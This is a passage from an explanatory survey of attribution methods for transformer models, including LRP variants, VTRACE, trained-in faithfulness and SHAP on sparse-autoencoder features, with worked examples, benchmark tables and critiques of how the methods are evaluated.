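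Layer normalization has an even stronger effect, reducing the total from gradient times input almost to zero. The remaining share is ε/(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that the layer adds to the variance. For a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 10^−6, this is about one millionth. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and layer normalization as the main reasons why gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalization as constants, as Mehri and colleagues later did in LibraGrad.

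Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the rule for divisors but let relevance flow back through the attention weights as well. When a weight multiplies a value, each receives half of the product's relevance:

R(A_i) = R(V_i) = [A_i·V_i / (2·O)] · R(O)

Suppose the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the values are 4 and −2, so that the output is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the output's relevance is also 2.5, the first weight and first value get 1.5 each, and the second weight and second value get −0.25 each, for a total of 2.5. Gradient times input would give 3, 3, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 5. The weights' share then passes back through the softmax, using its slopes at the actual logits, and a constant absorbs the remainder. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the method as gradient times input with altered slopes, which takes one backward pass.

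With CP-LRP or LibraGrad, the values in this example receive attributions of 3 and −0.5, and the attention weights receive none. This approach is simple and complete, but it ignores how tokens direct attention. If a question about a car leads the model to the right sentence in a passage, the sentence receives credit at the attention layer but the question does not. Where a network multiplies the outputs of two branches, LibraGrad halves the slopes of both.

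### How much the new rules help

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method on the language model LLaMa 2-7b. They replaced tokens in order of attribution, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. Attention rollout, one of the methods in the table, multiplies the attention weights from layer to layer and does not use the value vectors.

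| Method | Film reviews (high is good) | Wikipedia, next word (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Averaging over noisy copies barely improved the result on film reviews and made the Wikipedia result much worse than random. Achtibat and colleagues saw no noise in the attributions of language models, which suggests that the main problem there is that attention and normalization distort the gradient.

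The vision transformer did have noisy maps. CP-LRP scored 2.53 on it with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule, which favours positive contributions and reduces the noise. AttnLRP with the gamma rule scored 6.19, so nearly all of the improvement came from reducing noise rather than from AttnLRP's new attention rules.

Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad only on vision models. On a test that hides the most influential parts of the picture first, it raised FullGrad+'s average score across seven models from 40.6 to 64.2, compared with 44.9 for AttnLRP. They also switched off individual corrections on one transformer, EVA2-S. The full method scored 71.7. The score fell to 49.9 without the correction for layer normalization, but only to 61.2 without the corrections for both normalization and attention, so correcting attention but not normalization was worse than correcting neither.

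### Different scores for the same product

The scores from the half-and-half rule depend on how the network groups its multiplications. You et al. give the example of x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x1·(x2·x3). With either grouping, setting any one feature to zero reduces the output to zero. The rule therefore violates implementation invariance. It also did so in a small trained network. Two versions of the network computed the same function with different groupings, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

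You et al. then compared attributions with the effect of hiding one token at a time in BERT. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, while IMDB contains whole reviews. The table also shows the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first.

| Method | SST, correlation with single deletions | SST, LeRF minus MoRF | IMDB, correlation with single deletions | IMDB, LeRF minus MoRF |
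|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletions themselves | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

They conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. The evidence comes mainly from SST, since the two methods' correlations were almost equal on IMDB. The effect of deleting a single word is also a questionable target for whole reviews. When words were deleted cumulatively, ranking them by their individual effects scored less than half as high as either LRP method. The verdict probably appears more than once in a long review, so deleting one instance changes little, as with x1 and x2 in the running example.

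In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) describe another gap in earlier LRP methods, which assign no relevance to the information transformers receive about each token's position. As a result, the relevance scores don't sum correctly.

### Tracing a long answer back to a picture

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some take pictures as well as text. A detail in a picture may then affect the answer only through words that the model wrote in between. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, a paper from September 2026, propose a method called VTRACE for this case. It uses no gradients:

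1. For each pair of tokens, measure how far the earlier one's value, weighted by attention, pushes the later one in the direction of its total attention update. Subtract the average value for image or text tokens first, and keep only positive contributions.
2. Add up the contributions along all paths. If an image patch contributes 0.1 to the answer directly, 0.5 to a word in the reasoning, and that word contributes 0.4 to the answer, the total is 0.1 + 0.5·0.4 = 0.3.
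3. Blank out the image, the text and then both, and use the drops in the response's probability to set the balance between image and text scores.

In one example, the relevant patch, which showed an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st along the strongest path, and second when all paths were counted.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions, using Qwen3-VL-8B. They blurred image patches and replaced words with padding in order of attribution, then measured the average probability of the tokens in the original response. The table shows two of the six sets, with image and text ranked together. FlashTrace follows influence back through a limited number of reasoning steps, and HETA adds second derivatives to gradient scores.

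| Method | MMStar, insertion (high is good) | MMStar, deletion (low is good) | MathVista, insertion | MathVista, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.489 | 0.245 | 0.467 | 0.307 |
| Attention rollout | 0.501 | 0.273 | 0.501 | 0.331 |
| AttnLRP | 0.529 | 0.219 | 0.512 | 0.274 |
| FlashTrace | 0.554 | 0.204 | 0.574 | 0.241 |
| VTRACE | 0.581 | 0.180 | 0.647 | 0.178 |

VTRACE came first on all six sets. On average, it improved insertion by 7.1% and deletion by 18.0% over the strongest competitor. Its third step resembles the test, since both blank out inputs and measure the response, but this resemblance explains little of the lead. Removing that step lowered average insertion only from 0.610 to 0.602, while removing the indirect paths lowered it to 0.470. VTRACE needed 31 GB of memory for about 3,000 tokens, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP, which requires a backward pass for every token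 it explains.

The test keeps the response fixed, so the scores measure only how well the altered input supports the text the model already wrote, not what the model would have written from that input. Yuan and colleagues also replace each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far, and each point on the insertion curve with the highest, so one lucky step improves the rest of the curve.

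VTRACE's scores depended little on whether the answer was right. When it ranked image and text together, its deletion score was 0.171 for correct answers and 0.176 for wrong ones, and its insertion score was slightly better for the wrong ones (0.640 against 0.626). When it ranked only image patches, its deletion score was worse for wrong answers (0.398 against 0.333). An attribution can identify the evidence behind a mistake about as well as the evidence behind a correct answer, so a good score on these tests doesn't indicate that the answer is right.

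### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, proposed a definition of faithfulness that developers can train for. It has two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance ξ, so that |actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
- Validity: the intervention produces inputs of a kind that the model met in training.

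They argue that gradient methods fail on agreement because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word. Perturbation methods fail on validity because replacing words with zeros or random tokens gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Whether the criticism of gradients holds depends on the size of the intervention, as with x3 in the running example. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it exactly predicts the effect of replacing the whole input with the baseline, though the baseline may not be a valid input. Madsen and colleagues make a more careful claim elsewhere in the paper, that these methods can succeed but ordinary training does nothing to guarantee it.

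Their remedy is to train the model on missing words from the start, rather than by fine-tuning as in the earlier work on RoBERTa. Steerling-8B learns to reconstruct text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked. A token's score is the drop in the output's logit when a mask replaces it. The test is valid because the model was trained on masked text, and single-token scores agree with it automatically because they are the measured effects. Agreement isn't automatic when several tokens are masked at once, since two words may be substitutes for each other. A model trained to fill gaps can also predict many missing words, so a predictable word may score close to zero even if the model relied on it.

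The training included other constraints, which tie parts of the model to named concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

### Scoring features inside the model

Researchers also apply these methods to a model's internal units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea. Intervening on thousands of features is slow, so a gradient score that predicted the effect of each intervention would save a lot of time.

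In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the internal features of one layer. They computed each feature's average attribution for each probe's output, then raised each of 116 features and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

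| Score | Probe | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times activation | Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Probe weight | Linear | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | Neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | Neural network | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times activation | Neural network | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The first row covers three methods because they are algebraically identical for a linear probe. They can differ on the neural network, where they agreed with one another (0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

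The scores fail to predict direction partly because of how they were averaged. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the test sentences and in a reference sample. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly due to chance. The probe weight measures sensitivity and doesn't depend on this difference, which may be why it better predicts the direction of the effect when a feature's activation is raised by a set amount. Scores for individual sentences also avoid the problem, but among active features, their direction still had a correlation of only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network with the effect of switching a feature off.

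The attributions also explain the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2, which may use the same features differently. Some of the disagreement may come from that mismatch rather than from the gradients. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which internal features had changed. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, the scores ranked a changed feature above a random one 79% of the time. When they deleted the sentiment word, the rate fell to 52%, about chance.

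A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in rank. When there are too many internal features to test, gradient scores can help decide which to try first, but many influential features will rank low. Determining whether a feature raises or lowers the output requires intervening on it.
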